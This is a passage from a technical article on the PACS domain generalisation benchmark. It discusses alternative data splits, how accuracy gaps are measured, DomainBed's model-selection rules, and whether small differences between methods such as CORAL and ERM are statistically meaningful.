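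This relationship did not hold in their giraffe experiment. Replacing painted giraffes with sketched ones in the training set reduced the distance between training images and test sketches from 147.5 to 96.0, but accuracy fell from 61.7% to 13%. Style had become a misleading clue to the class, which neither FID nor the divergence used by Li and colleagues can detect, because neither uses the labels. Chen and Xia's measure does compare labels, within matched pairs of images.

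### Other ways to split the same images

Other splits of PACS pose quite different problems from the standard test.

With one training domain, a method can't compare domains to find what they share, so many methods create variety by altering or generating images. *PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a text-to-image model to generate images that are difficult for the current classifier. Some experiments use only two domains. *CFL* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2025) trains on cartoons and tests on sketches, so it leaves out half of the PACS domains and doesn't test the large shift from photos to sketches.

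PACS has four domains, so there are six ways to choose two for training. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* gives results for all six. The table compares ERM with MMD, a method that makes feature distributions similar across the training domains.

| Training domains | Test domains | ERM (%) | MMD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting, cartoon | Photo, sketch | 86.8 | 92.6 |
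| Art painting, photo | Cartoon, sketch | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Art painting, sketch | Cartoon, photo | 90.7 | 89.7 |
| Cartoon, photo | Art painting, sketch | 83.5 | 86.9 |
| Cartoon, sketch | Art painting, photo | 84.8 | 74.2 |
| Photo, sketch | Art painting, cartoon | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Average | | 83.5 | 83.9 |

The averages are almost equal, but MMD is six points better than ERM in the first row and more than ten points worse in the fifth. A researcher who tried only one split could conclude that either method is better. The lowest ERM score comes from training on paintings and photos, the two domains with the most natural colour and shading. Both splits that train on cartoons and test partly on sketches score at least 11 points higher, which suggests that cartoons help a network to recognise sketches. This is only a hint, because the other test domain also changes from row to row.

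Sivaprasad and colleagues pick one domain per class and keep those images for testing. A network might train on giraffes in every domain except photos and on guitars in every domain except sketches, then be tested on photos of giraffes and sketches of guitars. With four choices for each of seven classes, there are 4⁷ = 16,384 possible splits. The standard test uses only the four splits that withhold the same domain for every class.

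Although the network trains on all four styles in the class-wise test, ERM scored only 79.6% on one such split, compared with 89.1% in the standard test with the same backbone. Style is again a misleading clue, because if no training photo shows a giraffe, the network can learn that photos are not giraffes. Gradient reversal, which trains a network so that its features do not reveal the domain, scored lower than ERM in the standard test (83.7%) but higher on the class-wise split (86.2%). The test images differ, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, but the change in ranking fits the explanation that removing information about style helps most when style is misleading.

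Sivaprasad and colleagues say that the standard test changes only P(X) and keeps class proportions similar across domains. The counts above contradict this, so the standard test probably has a mild form of the same problem. For example, when the training pool includes sketches, an outline image is much more likely to show a horse than a house.

*Open domain generalisation* withholds classes as well as a domain. *Tackling Long-Tailed Category Distribution Under Domain Shifts* (2022) uses a version in which each training domain has only some of the classes, while the held-out domain has all seven. The network is therefore tested on an unfamiliar style after training on data in which style and class were correlated.

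### PACS in recent research

Researchers still treat PACS as a standard test despite the doubts about its purpose. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) test a new optimiser on five standard datasets, including PACS. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) calls PACS an important benchmark and uses the standard split.

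Besides accuracy on PACS, that paper reports which causal structure its method chooses. The candidate structures are different assumptions about how class, style and image depend on one another. The method chose one structure when photos or cartoons were held out and a different one when art paintings were held out. The choice was the same in all five runs for photos and art paintings, and in four of five for cartoons. Nobody knows the true causal structure of PACS, so the experiment can show that the choices are stable but not that they are correct.

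## What goes into an accuracy gap

To measure how much accuracy a network loses when the style changes, researchers need to compare its held-out accuracy, such as 79% on sketches, with a second accuracy. They use two kinds. One is the target-trained ceiling, which in this case is the accuracy of a network trained on labelled sketches. The other is the original network's accuracy on new images from its training domains, which here are photos, paintings and cartoons.

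### Two gaps with different references

Write A(s→t) for the accuracy on domain t of a network trained on s. Let s be the pooled training domains and t the held-out domain. The two gaps are:

- ceiling gap = A(t→t) − A(s→t)
- training-domain gap = A(s→s) − A(s→t)

The ceiling gap compares two networks on the same kind of image. The training-domain gap compares one network on two kinds of image. Subtract one gap from the other, and the held-out accuracy cancels:

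training-domain gap − ceiling gap = A(s→s) − A(t→t)

The right-hand side does not involve transfer between domains. It is positive whenever the held-out domain is harder than the training domains even for a network trained on it. Suppose a network trained on photos, paintings and cartoons gets 95% on new images from those domains and 85% on sketches, and a network trained on sketches also gets 85% on sketches. The ceiling gap is zero because the change of style has not lowered accuracy, but the training-domain gap is still ten points.

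With a single training domain, the accuracy on fresh images from that domain is the domain's own ceiling. For the digit collections, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* reports this accuracy as 99.4% for MNIST and 92.2% for SVHN.

| Training domain | Test domain | Accuracy (%) | Ceiling gap | Training-domain gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | about 25 | 67 | 74 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 54.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 |

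The accuracy gap is about 23 points larger for SVHN than for MNIST when measured against the ceilings, and about 37 points larger when measured against accuracy on the training domains. The extra 14 points arise only because house numbers are harder to read than MNIST digits.

Difficulty can also vary from image to image. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested them on three other collections of the same classes. Accuracy was 83% on CIFAR-10's own test images and 71%, 69% and 57% on the others. For each test image, they averaged the class probabilities predicted by several networks and computed the entropy of that average, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The image's "confusion score" is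 this entropy averaged over training. Images with high scores caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the new collections had more of them.

A drop in accuracy can come from a larger share of hard images. The confusion score doesn't show why those images are hard, because it depends on the training set. A sketch would probably score as confusing with networks trained on photos, even if networks trained on sketches could classify it easily. A target-trained ceiling, which is the accuracy of a network trained on the target domain, is better for telling whether images are hard in themselves or hard only for networks trained on other domains.

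### Is the ceiling an upper bound?

Li and colleagues used the ceiling gap to compare PACS with VLCS, which contains only photos. The gap averaged 20.2 points on PACS and 10.0 on VLCS, which is the basis for their estimate that it is twice as large on PACS.

ERM's held-out accuracy averaged 67% on PACS and 72% on VLCS, a smaller difference than the one between the two accuracy gaps. If the gaps come from these same runs, the ceilings averaged about 87% on PACS and 82% on VLCS. In that case, about half of the difference between the gaps is due to lower held-out accuracy on PACS, and the other half is due to PACS being easier to learn from labelled images of the right domain.

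Li and colleagues read the gap as the room a domain generalisation method has to improve. They say this reading assumes the ceiling is an upper bound, and there are reasons to doubt that.

The ceiling can be too low because a single domain has few images. PACS has 1,670 photos and 8,321 images in the other three domains. A network trained on the larger set could classify photos more accurately than one trained on the photos, if having five times as many images raised accuracy more than the change in style lowered it. Training on all four domains and testing on photos not used in training would give a fairer ceiling.

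The ceiling also depends on the network. Sivaprasad and colleagues trained a newer network, Inception-ResNet, with ERM and got an average held-out accuracy of 89.0% on PACS. They trained on no images from the held-out domain, yet their accuracy is above the 87% ceiling implied by Li and colleagues' figures. Choosing their models with an oracle helped a little, but most of the improvement must come from the newer network and its training, which would presumably raise the ceiling too. A ceiling from one paper therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a held-out accuracy from another.

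In a different sense, the ceiling may be too high for any domain generalisation method to reach. A network trained on PACS sketches can learn that only 2% of them show houses, and use this when a drawing is unclear. A domain generalisation method tested on sketches could not know this, because it trains without them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask how anyone could establish an upper bound on what is achievable without data from the test domain, and leave the question open. The ceiling gap is best read as the value of having labelled images from the test domain.

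### Reading the scores domain by domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed for comparing methods under equal conditions. It trains ResNet-50, a much stronger network than the AlexNet of the original PACS experiments. Here are the ERM results from both papers:

| Held-out domain | Images | AlexNet, Li and colleagues (%) | ResNet-50, DomainBed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3 | 88.1 |
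| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7 | 97.8 |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.1 | 79.1 |
| Mean over domains | | 67.1 | 85.7 |
| Mean weighted by images | | 63.7 | 83.8 |

For DomainBed, the usual average is

(88.1 + 78.0 + 97.8 + 79.1) / 4 ≈ 85.7

Weighting each accuracy by the number of images in its domain gives

(2,048 × 88.1 + 2,344 × 78.0 + 1,670 × 97.8 + 3,929 × 79.1) / 9,991 ≈ 83.8

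The weighted mean is lower because sketches make up 39% of the images and photos only 17%. The plain mean is the expected accuracy on a randomly chosen PACS domain, and the weighted mean is that on a randomly chosen PACS image. Neither matches a situation a deployed system would meet, so the choice between them is a convention.

The choice between a plain and a weighted mean can change the order of methods. DomainBed includes MLDG, which simulates a change of domain during training, and IRM, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. MLDG has the higher plain mean (84.8% against 84.4%), but IRM has the higher weighted mean (82.7% against 82.2%) because it does better on sketches. Both differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

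In DomainBed, accuracy on PACS is 18.7 points higher for photos than for sketches. This does not mean that the shift to sketches is 18.7 points larger than the shift to photos, because the scores are accuracies rather than gaps, and the highest achievable accuracy may differ between the two domains. The scores also come from different networks, one trained on paintings, cartoons and sketches and the other on paintings, cartoons and photos. The sketch domain has a larger share of animals, which are easy to confuse with one another, and both networks were pretrained on photos.

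The shift to sketches almost certainly lowers accuracy more than the shift to photos, but showing this takes an estimate of the sketch ceiling as well as the scores. No accuracy can exceed 100%, so the ceiling gap for photos is at most 2.2 points. The gap for sketches is larger than that if their ceiling is above 81.3%, which is very likely. In the experiments of Sivaprasad and colleagues, Inception-ResNet classified about 87% of sketches correctly without training on any. ResNet-50 is a weaker network, but with thousands of labelled sketches to train on, it should pass 81.3%.

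The training-domain gap for photos could be negative. If the network got 96% on fresh paintings, cartoons and sketches, its 97.8% on photos would give a gap of −1.8 points. That would mean only that photos are easy for this network, not that a change of style improves accuracy.

In DomainBed, the scores for cartoons and sketches differ by about one point, which is too close to rank them given standard errors of 1.3 points for cartoons and 0.9 for sketches. With AlexNet, sketches scored nine points lower than cartoons. Both experiments used the same images, so the relative difficulty of two domains depends on the network and its training as well as on the images.

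### A bound on the test error

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a theoretical result by Ben-David and colleagues (2010) that bounds the error on a test domain. They mention it to explain the thinking behind choosing a model by its accuracy on the training domains. For a classifier h from a family H, such as all networks of a certain shape, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ

It has the following parts:

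- **Test error, ε_T(h),** is the share of images that h gets wrong in the test domain T.
- **Source error, ε_S(h),** is its error on new images from the training distribution S.
- **Divergence, ½d(S,T),** is about how differently classifiers disagree in the two domains. Take any two classifiers from H and find how often they disagree on S and how often on T. The divergence is the largest possible difference between these two rates. It requires no labels.
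- **Best joint error, λ,** is the smallest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) that any single classifier h′ in H can reach.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier with the best joint error.

1. If h gets a test image wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on T.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½d(S,T) higher on T than on S.
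3. On S, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
4. Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms sum to λ.

Moving the source error to the left-hand side gives

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) ≤ ½d(S,T) + λ

The left-hand side is the training-domain gap, written with errors instead of accuracies. The bound allows a large gap if either the divergence or the best joint error is large, and we cannot tell which from the size of the gap.

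Suppose a network gets almost every new photo, painting and cartoon right but a fifth of the sketches wrong. It may be relying on colour, when a classifier based on shape would do well in all four styles. The best joint error is then close to zero, so the divergence has to account for the gap. Or a fifth of the sketches may be too crude for any classifier to recognise, in which case the best joint error is at least 0.2. The training-domain gap is about 20 points in both cases. The ceiling gap distinguishes them, because it is about 20 points if the network relies on colour and about zero if the sketches are too crude.

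A large ceiling gap can come from reliance on colour or from a conflict in the labels. If the people who labelled the sketches had followed a different convention from the other labellers, a network trained on sketches would learn that convention and the ceiling would be high. The ceiling gap would then be large even for a network that ignored colour.

*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes the best joint error as "non-estimable" because in adaptation nobody has labels for the test domain. Benchmark makers have those labels, so they can estimate this error by training one classifier on all the domains together, although the estimate would be too high if that classifier were poor.

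The bound gives no useful number for a deep network on PACS. Photos and sketches are easy to tell apart, so a flexible family H probably contains two classifiers that agree on almost every photo and disagree on almost every sketch. The divergence is then close to 1, and the bound only limits the test error to about 100%. A less flexible family would have a smaller divergence but might have a larger best joint error. The share of a gap attributed to each term therefore depends on the choice of H as well as the images.

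### Splitting the error by retraining the final layer

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) divide the test error into parts that experimenters can measure. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier, which is the final layer. They keep the feature extractor fixed, train new linear classifiers on its features using labelled test-domain images, and compare the errors.

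| Component of the test error | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | The network's error on the training domains |
| Test set inseparability | The lowest test-domain error that any linear classifier can reach on these features, minus the error on the training domains |
| Training-test misalignment | The test-domain error of one linear classifier fitted to all domains together, minus that lowest error |
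| Classifier non-invariance | The network's actual test-domain error, minus the error of the jointly fitted classifier |

For example, if the four errors are 3%, 8%, 12% and 21%, the components are 3, 5, 4 and 9 percentage points, which add up to the test error of 21%.

All the terms except underfitting add up to the training-domain gap. Misalignment and non-invariance together make up a version of the ceiling gap in which only the final layer is trained on the test domain, whereas the usual ceiling retrains the features as well. Inseparability remains when the features have lost information that the test domain needs, or when the test images are harder. The decomposition cannot distinguish between these two causes either.

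Galstyan and colleagues applied this to two datasets. Their version of Colored MNIST has five domains, and within each domain every digit class has its own colour. A network can therefore learn to classify digits by colour, which fails in a new domain where the colours are different. Most methods misclassified more than 80% of the images in the unseen domain. Underfitting and inseparability were still close to zero, so the features contained enough information to tell the digits apart. The error came from misalignment and the final classifier. One method, which penalises statistical dependence between features and domain, reduced the error to 9% when its penalty had the right strength.

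The other dataset, Camelyon17, has 450,000 small images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, for detecting tumours. Three hospitals supplied the training images, one the validation images and one the test images. Inseparability was the largest component for the networks that did well, so the features themselves were inadequate for a new hospital. Making features more alike across hospitals was not associated with lower error.

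Galstyan and colleagues then took a ResNet-50 with features pretrained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained only the final classifier:

| Training | Error, validation hospital (%) | Error, test hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, from random weights | 16.4 | 28.7 |
| Final classifier only, on frozen features | 13.8 | 7.7 |
| The same, without a penalty on large weights | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Estimated lowest error for the frozen features | 12.3 | 6.2 |

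The error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to about 7%. Freezing is only one possible reason, because the model also changed from a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch to a pretrained ResNet-50.

In the validation column, the "lowest" error is 12.3%, but a classifier trained only on other hospitals reached 9.7%. Galstyan and colleagues explain that the fitting procedure can miss the best classifier. A target-trained ceiling can likewise be too low, because it is the result of one training run and not a true limit.

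The experiments did not include PACS. The method assumes that classes occur in the same proportions in every domain, but PACS has ten times as many sketched horses as sketched houses. Applying the method to PACS would therefore require reweighting the classes. The results from the two datasets differ too much for either to reliably indicate what the decomposition would show on PACS.

### Adding training domains one at a time

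The training domains affect the gap too. Sivaprasad and colleagues added PACS domains to the training set one at a time while keeping the held-out domain, and therefore its ceiling, the same. Held-out accuracy rose, which reduced the ceiling gap by the same amount. The number of training images stayed the same, so more images cannot explain the rise.

Sivaprasad and colleagues favour greater variety as the explanation, but the new domain may instead have happened to resemble the held-out one. With sketches held out, they trained first on photos, then added paintings and finally cartoons. Like sketches, cartoons have drawn outlines, so they might have helped even without the other two domains. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried one random order for each held-out domain. Training on all seven combinations of the three available domains would separate the two explanations. On digits, variety alone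 is not always enough, since adding handwriting to the best single training domain lowered accuracy on house numbers.

### How much of the PACS gap is colour and texture?

Networks pretrained on ImageNet tend to rely on surface texture more than people do when recognising objects. Sketches have hardly any texture, so this bias could explain much of the accuracy gap on sketches. Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, tried to reduce the bias by replacing an average of one in ten training images with a version that a style-transfer network had redrawn in the style of a painting. Each redrawn image kept its original label, so a horse was still labelled a horse even though its texture had changed.

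They also tested whether the networks relied on shape or texture, using images with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as the outline of a house filled with a dog's fur. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. Shape accuracy and texture accuracy measure how well a new linear classifier can predict the shape class and the texture class from the network's features. All the networks below are ResNet-18s trained with sketches as the held-out domain.

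| Training images | Sketch accuracy (%) | Shape bias (%) | Shape accuracy (%) | Texture accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.7 | 5.2 | 47.0 | 100.0 |
| Random flips, crops and colour changes | 71.9 | 8.6 | 52.7 | 99.4 |
| The same, plus stylised images | 78.9 | 29.1 | 59.1 | 99.1 |

Changing the training images raised accuracy on sketches by 13 points without any new labels. Stylisation accounts for seven points, and the flips, crops and colour changes for the other six. The features kept nearly all their texture information, so the final classifier probably learned to rely on it less. Even the network trained on stylised images classified by texture in 71% of the conflicting cases. That need not lower its accuracy much on sketches, which have no misleading texture.

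Stylisation may also help simply because some of the altered images look more like sketches. When Somavarapu and colleagues took styles from the other training domains instead of from outside paintings, sketch accuracy was 79.9%. It was 79.6% with styles from cartoons alone, but only 74.5% with art paintings alone and 74.0% with photos alone. Almost all of the benefit thus came from cartoons, the style closest to sketches. The outside paintings did nearly as well as the cartoons, which suggests that resemblance isn't the whole explanation, although a large collection of paintings may include some that look like drawings.

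Texture is useful to a classifier as well as misleading. When Somavarapu and colleagues stylised every training image instead of a quarter of them, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 75.4% on sketches and from 77.6% to 72.1% on cartoons.

A separate comparison by Sivaprasad and colleagues suggests that sketches are the special case. They trained six different networks with and without random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Averaged over the six networks, these alterations changed accuracy as follows:

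| Held-out domain | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Sketch | +4.9 |
| Art painting | +1.1 |
| Photo | +0.3 |
| Cartoon | +0.2 |

Accuracy on sketches rose for all six networks. Crops and flips should help about equally in every domain, so most of the extra gain on sketches probably comes from making colour less reliable as a clue.

Reliance on colour and texture therefore seems to account for a large part of the sketch gap. Somavarapu and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a network trained on sketches, but if that ceiling was about 95%, the ceiling gap was about 29 points, and altering the training images closed 13 of them. The share due to colour and texture could be lower, because some of the gain may come from the altered images resembling sketches. It could also be higher, because the network trained on stylised images still preferred texture.

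By contrast, colour changes had almost no effect on the cartoon gap. DomainBed's ERM misclassified 22% of cartoons even though its training images had random colour changes and some were converted to grey. Exaggerated proportions may explain part of the gap. The choice of settings also contributes, since ERM's accuracy rose from 78% to 83% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using labelled cartoons.

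The usual PACS average hides this difference between domains. A gain of 13 points on sketches alone raises the average by 3.3 points, slightly more than the 3.2-point gap between the best and worst of the nine methods in DomainBed. A method could therefore go from last place to first by making its network less dependent on colour and texture, without getting better at recognising cartoons.

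## How networks, tuning and chance affect the ranking of methods

The margins between methods on PACS have been small from the start. Li and colleagues compared nine methods in the original paper, and their own had the highest average accuracy, 69.2% against 67.1% for ERM. But it came first only on cartoons, while uDICA scored highest on art paintings and photos. DSN, a domain adaptation method that Li and colleagues modified to work without target images, scored highest on sketches, with 58.6% against 57.5% for their own method. Their table gives one figure for each method and domain, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they trained the networks again.

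In Li and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary choice of how many layers to train affected accuracy more than their new method did. Accuracy averaged 62.3% when they trained only the final layer of the pretrained network. Training all the layers, as ERM does, raised it by 4.8 points, and their method added another 2.2.

### Better networks and better training

ERM's average accuracy on PACS rose from 67.1% in the 2017 paper to 85.7% in the first version of DomainBed in 2020. This increase is more than eight times the gain from Li and colleagues' method.

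Part of the rise came from changes in training, with the same network. In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) trained the same AlexNet by ERM with random flips and crops and their own training settings. It reached 71.8%, which is 2.6 points above the method that had beaten ERM in 2017.

Larger networks helped more. For the version of the DomainBed paper published in 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM on PACS with two sizes of network, with and without random changes to the training images (crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey):

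| Network | Unaltered images (%) | Altered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.6 ± 0.3 | 79.1 ± 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.2 ± 0.6 | 85.5 ± 0.2 |

Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 3.6 points without the alterations and by 6.4 points with them. The alterations helped ResNet-50 but made no clear difference to ResNet-18, so the value of even this standard technique depended on the network.

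Published scores are hard to compare when they come from different networks. The 2021 paper lists the methods Epi-FCR and MMLD at 72.0% and 81.8% on PACS, almost ten points apart. Cappio Borlino and colleagues give results for both methods on both networks, which show that the Epi-FCR figure comes from AlexNet and the MMLD figure from ResNet-18. MMLD leads by 2.4 points when both methods use AlexNet and by 0.3 points when both use ResNet-18.

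A method's lead can also depend on how much of the network the experimenter trains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* froze the pretrained layers so that every method used the same features, and its method beat the others on PACS by about two points. With a fully trained ResNet-18 and photos held out, the method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%. This is only a weak sign that the lead disappears, because the lead on photos was at most 0.8 points with frozen layers. Sketches would be a better test, since ERM with frozen layers got only 37.6% of them right.

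### How DomainBed compares methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed because papers used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, and some did not explain how they had tuned their methods at all. The 2020 version compares nine methods on seven datasets. For PACS, the procedure is:

1. Start every method from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and use the same random alterations of the images.
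2. Split each domain at random into 80% and 20%. The larger part is for training, or for the final test if the domain is held out. The smaller part is for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not learn.
3. For each method and held-out domain, draw 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. They include the learning rate and batch size and, for most methods other than ERM, the strength of an extra penalty.
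4. Train a network with each combination and choose one by a fixed rule.
5. Repeat everything three times with new splits, new draws and new random starting values. Report the mean and its standard error.

This procedure required training 45,900 networks across all datasets. The last step, repeating the hyperparameter search, is stricter than the usual practice of choosing the hyperparameters once and retraining with different random seeds, because the error bar then includes luck in the search. If the search is run only once and its 20 draws happen to include excellent settings for method A but not for method B, A can win every retraining through that luck.

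No method improved on ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point. The scores are close partly because many of the methods become ERM when their extra penalty is zero, so a search that includes small penalties can find settings that behave almost like ERM.

### Three rules for choosing a network

Step 4 needs a selection rule, and DomainBed offers three. Suppose sketches are the held-out domain.

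Training-domain validation trains one network on photos, paintings and cartoons for each combination of settings. It keeps the network with the highest accuracy on the 20% of images from those three domains that were held out from training. This assumes that the test images resemble the training images.

**Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains three networks for each hyperparameter combination, leaving out a different one of the three training domains each time and testing on that domain. It picks the combination with the highest average accuracy and retrains on all three domains. It assumes that training and test domains come from one distribution over domains.

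**Oracle selection** uses the same training as the first rule but selects the network with the highest accuracy on a labelled 20% of the sketches. Accuracy is measured only on the final state of each network, so each search uses these labelled sketches 20 times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this rule for comparison and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

In all three cases, the reported score is the accuracy on the other 80% of the sketches. The 2020 results on PACS were:

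| Method | Training-domain (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| IRM | 84.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| GroupDRO | 84.1 | 83.1 | 87.2 |
| Mixup | 84.3 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| MLDG | 84.8 | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| CORAL | 86.0 | 83.6 | 86.9 |
| MMD | 85.0 | 82.8 | 87.1 |
| DANN | 84.6 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| C-DANN | 82.8 | 81.7 | 85.7 |

Changing the tuning rule moves ERM's score by up to 3.8 points, while the best and worst methods under any one rule differ by at most 3.2. CORAL ranks first under the first rule, DANN under the second and GroupDRO under the third. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to training domains with larger errors, is eighth under the first rule.

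Comparing scores obtained with different model-selection rules can produce a false gain. Five of the eight rival methods score higher with oracle selection than ERM does with training-domain validation. When ERM also uses oracle selection, only GroupDRO beats it, by 0.1 points.

Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real test most closely, but it gives the lowest scores for every method. One likely reason is that the hyperparameters are chosen for networks trained on two domains and then used for a network trained on three.

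Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule that uses only the training domains can pick the best network for every possible test domain. If a test domain contained only one image, which two networks classify differently, the better network would depend on that image's label, which the training domains do not determine.

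Liu and colleagues also measured how much the choice of checkpoint matters within a single training run. They trained five methods, including ERM and CORAL, on PACS and two other datasets, for a total of 540 runs, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The usual rule is to pick the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation images from the training domains. Their alternative is to pick, from all checkpoints within half a point of that accuracy, the one whose predicted probabilities fit those images best.

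The two rules chose different checkpoints in 264 runs. In 76 of these, the alternative rule lowered held-out accuracy by at least one point, and in about one run in twenty by three points or more. Its average effect was small, so it also raised accuracy in some runs. Two checkpoints that look almost equally good on the training domains can therefore differ in held-out accuracy by more than most methods differ from ERM.

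Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, argue that DomainBed may understate how well existing methods perform, because its random search cannot use the test domain and validation accuracy is often a poor guide to test accuracy. They are right about validation accuracy, but a deployed system would face the same difficulty, so a method that does well only when tuned on test data has not solved domain generalisation.

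A stronger version of the objection is that 20 random draws cover ERM's few hyperparameters more thoroughly than DANN's dozen or so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked this for the 2021 version of their paper and found that using more than 20 draws did not significantly improve their results.

### Is CORAL better than ERM?

In the 2020 results with training-domain validation, CORAL scored 86.0 ± 0.2 on PACS and ERM 85.7 ± 0.5, where the second number is the standard error over three repeats. For two independent averages, the standard error of the difference is

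√(0.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.54

The difference of 0.3 points is about half its standard error. With three repeats per method, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.5 points here, to be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to +1.8 points. The experiment therefore shows neither that CORAL is better nor that the two methods are equal.

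In the 2021 version, CORAL scores 86.2 ± 0.3 and ERM 85.5 ± 0.2. The difference of 0.7 points is about 1.9 standard errors, which again is not significant. Combining the two versions gives CORAL a lead of about 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.3. CORAL may well have a small real advantage on PACS, but it was singled out for having the highest of many close scores, and such a score is usually partly due to luck.

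These standard errors leave out another kind of chance. All the repeats use the same 9,991 images, and a new collection of images in the same styles would give slightly different scores. If the images are independent, an accuracy p measured on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For DomainBed's ERM, tested on 80% of each domain, this comes to 0.80 points for art paintings, 0.96 for cartoons, 0.40 for photos and 0.73 for sketches. The standard error of the four-domain average is

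√(0.80² + 0.96² + 0.40² + 0.73²) / 4 ≈ 0.37

The PACS average has a sampling error of about 0.4 points even if training involves no randomness. The same calculation for pooled training on Digits-5, with about 9,000 test images per domain, gives about 0.2 points. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from the choice of domains, which is separate and probably larger.

If two methods were tested on different images, the sampling error of the difference between their accuracies would be √2 times as large as for a single accuracy, or about 0.5 points on PACS. But methods on PACS classify the same images, so only the images that exactly one method gets right affect the difference. If these make up a share d of n images, and the two accuracies are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

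Suppose two networks each classify 84% of 8,000 images correctly. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.58 points for their difference. If exactly one network is right on 6% of the images, the paired calculation gives √(0.06/8,000), or 0.27 points. Pairing therefore roughly halves the standard error without extra images or training. Two training runs of the same method also disagree on some images, so experimenters would still need several runs of each method.

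Liu and colleagues paired whole runs instead of images. They applied both of their selection rules to each of 360 training runs on two datasets other than PACS and took the difference in held-out accuracy. They then resampled the 360 differences with replacement 10,000 times (a paired bootstrap) to see how much the average varied. The mean gain was 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so even 360 paired runs were not enough to distinguish a gain of 0.2 points from no gain.

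### Does the ranking survive a repeat?

The two versions of the DomainBed paper provide a rough test of how stable the ranking is, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported new results for the original nine methods in 2021. With training-domain validation on PACS, CORAL again ranked first among the nine, ERM second and C-DANN last. The middle of the ranking changed more, with Mixup rising from seventh to joint fourth and IRM falling from sixth to eighth.

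The rank correlation between the two versions is about 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Within the 2020 results, the ranking under training-domain validation has a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ranking under each of the other two selection rules. Nine closely spaced methods are too few for precise figures, but the contrast suggests that a PACS ranking depends more on the selection rule than on chance variation in a single study.

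*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark for data that combine video and sound, ranked nine methods under each of three random seeds. The same two methods took the top two places every time and the same method always came last, while most of the others changed places between seeds.

The benchmark paper concludes that the top three methods are too close to rank, and that the best method's two-point lead over ERM is comparable to the variation between seeds. The first conclusion seems right, but the second may be too cautious. The same two methods finished on top under all three seeds. If all nine methods were equally good and the seeds were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,300. The leading pair is therefore probably better than most of the other methods. Comparing each method's average and spread can miss this.

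### Methods that beat ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that other methods might improve on ERM with better implementations, and that a broad negative claim can't be proved outside a specific experimental setting. They did not claim that nothing beats ERM, though DomainBed's conclusion is sometimes taken to mean this.

The 2021 DomainBed paper lists a higher published result on PACS than its own. RSC, which makes a network learn additional features by suppressing the ones it relies on most, had a published average of 87.8%, against 85.5% for DomainBed's ERM. The paper's claim that ERM outperformed earlier work was about the average over four datasets, where ERM scored 81.9% and the best published result for each dataset averaged 81.6%. In DomainBed's own run, RSC scored 85.2 ± 0.9% on PACS. Both RSC results came from a ResNet-50, so network size does not explain the 2.6-point difference,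 but tuning, implementation or chance might.

A clearer improvement came from averaging the weights of a network, the numbers that training adjusts. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, observed that ERM reaches its best validation accuracy on PACS within about six passes through the data and then fluctuates a lot, so its final score depends heavily on which checkpoint the experimenter keeps. Their method avoids choosing one:

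1. Monitor the loss on validation images from the training domains.
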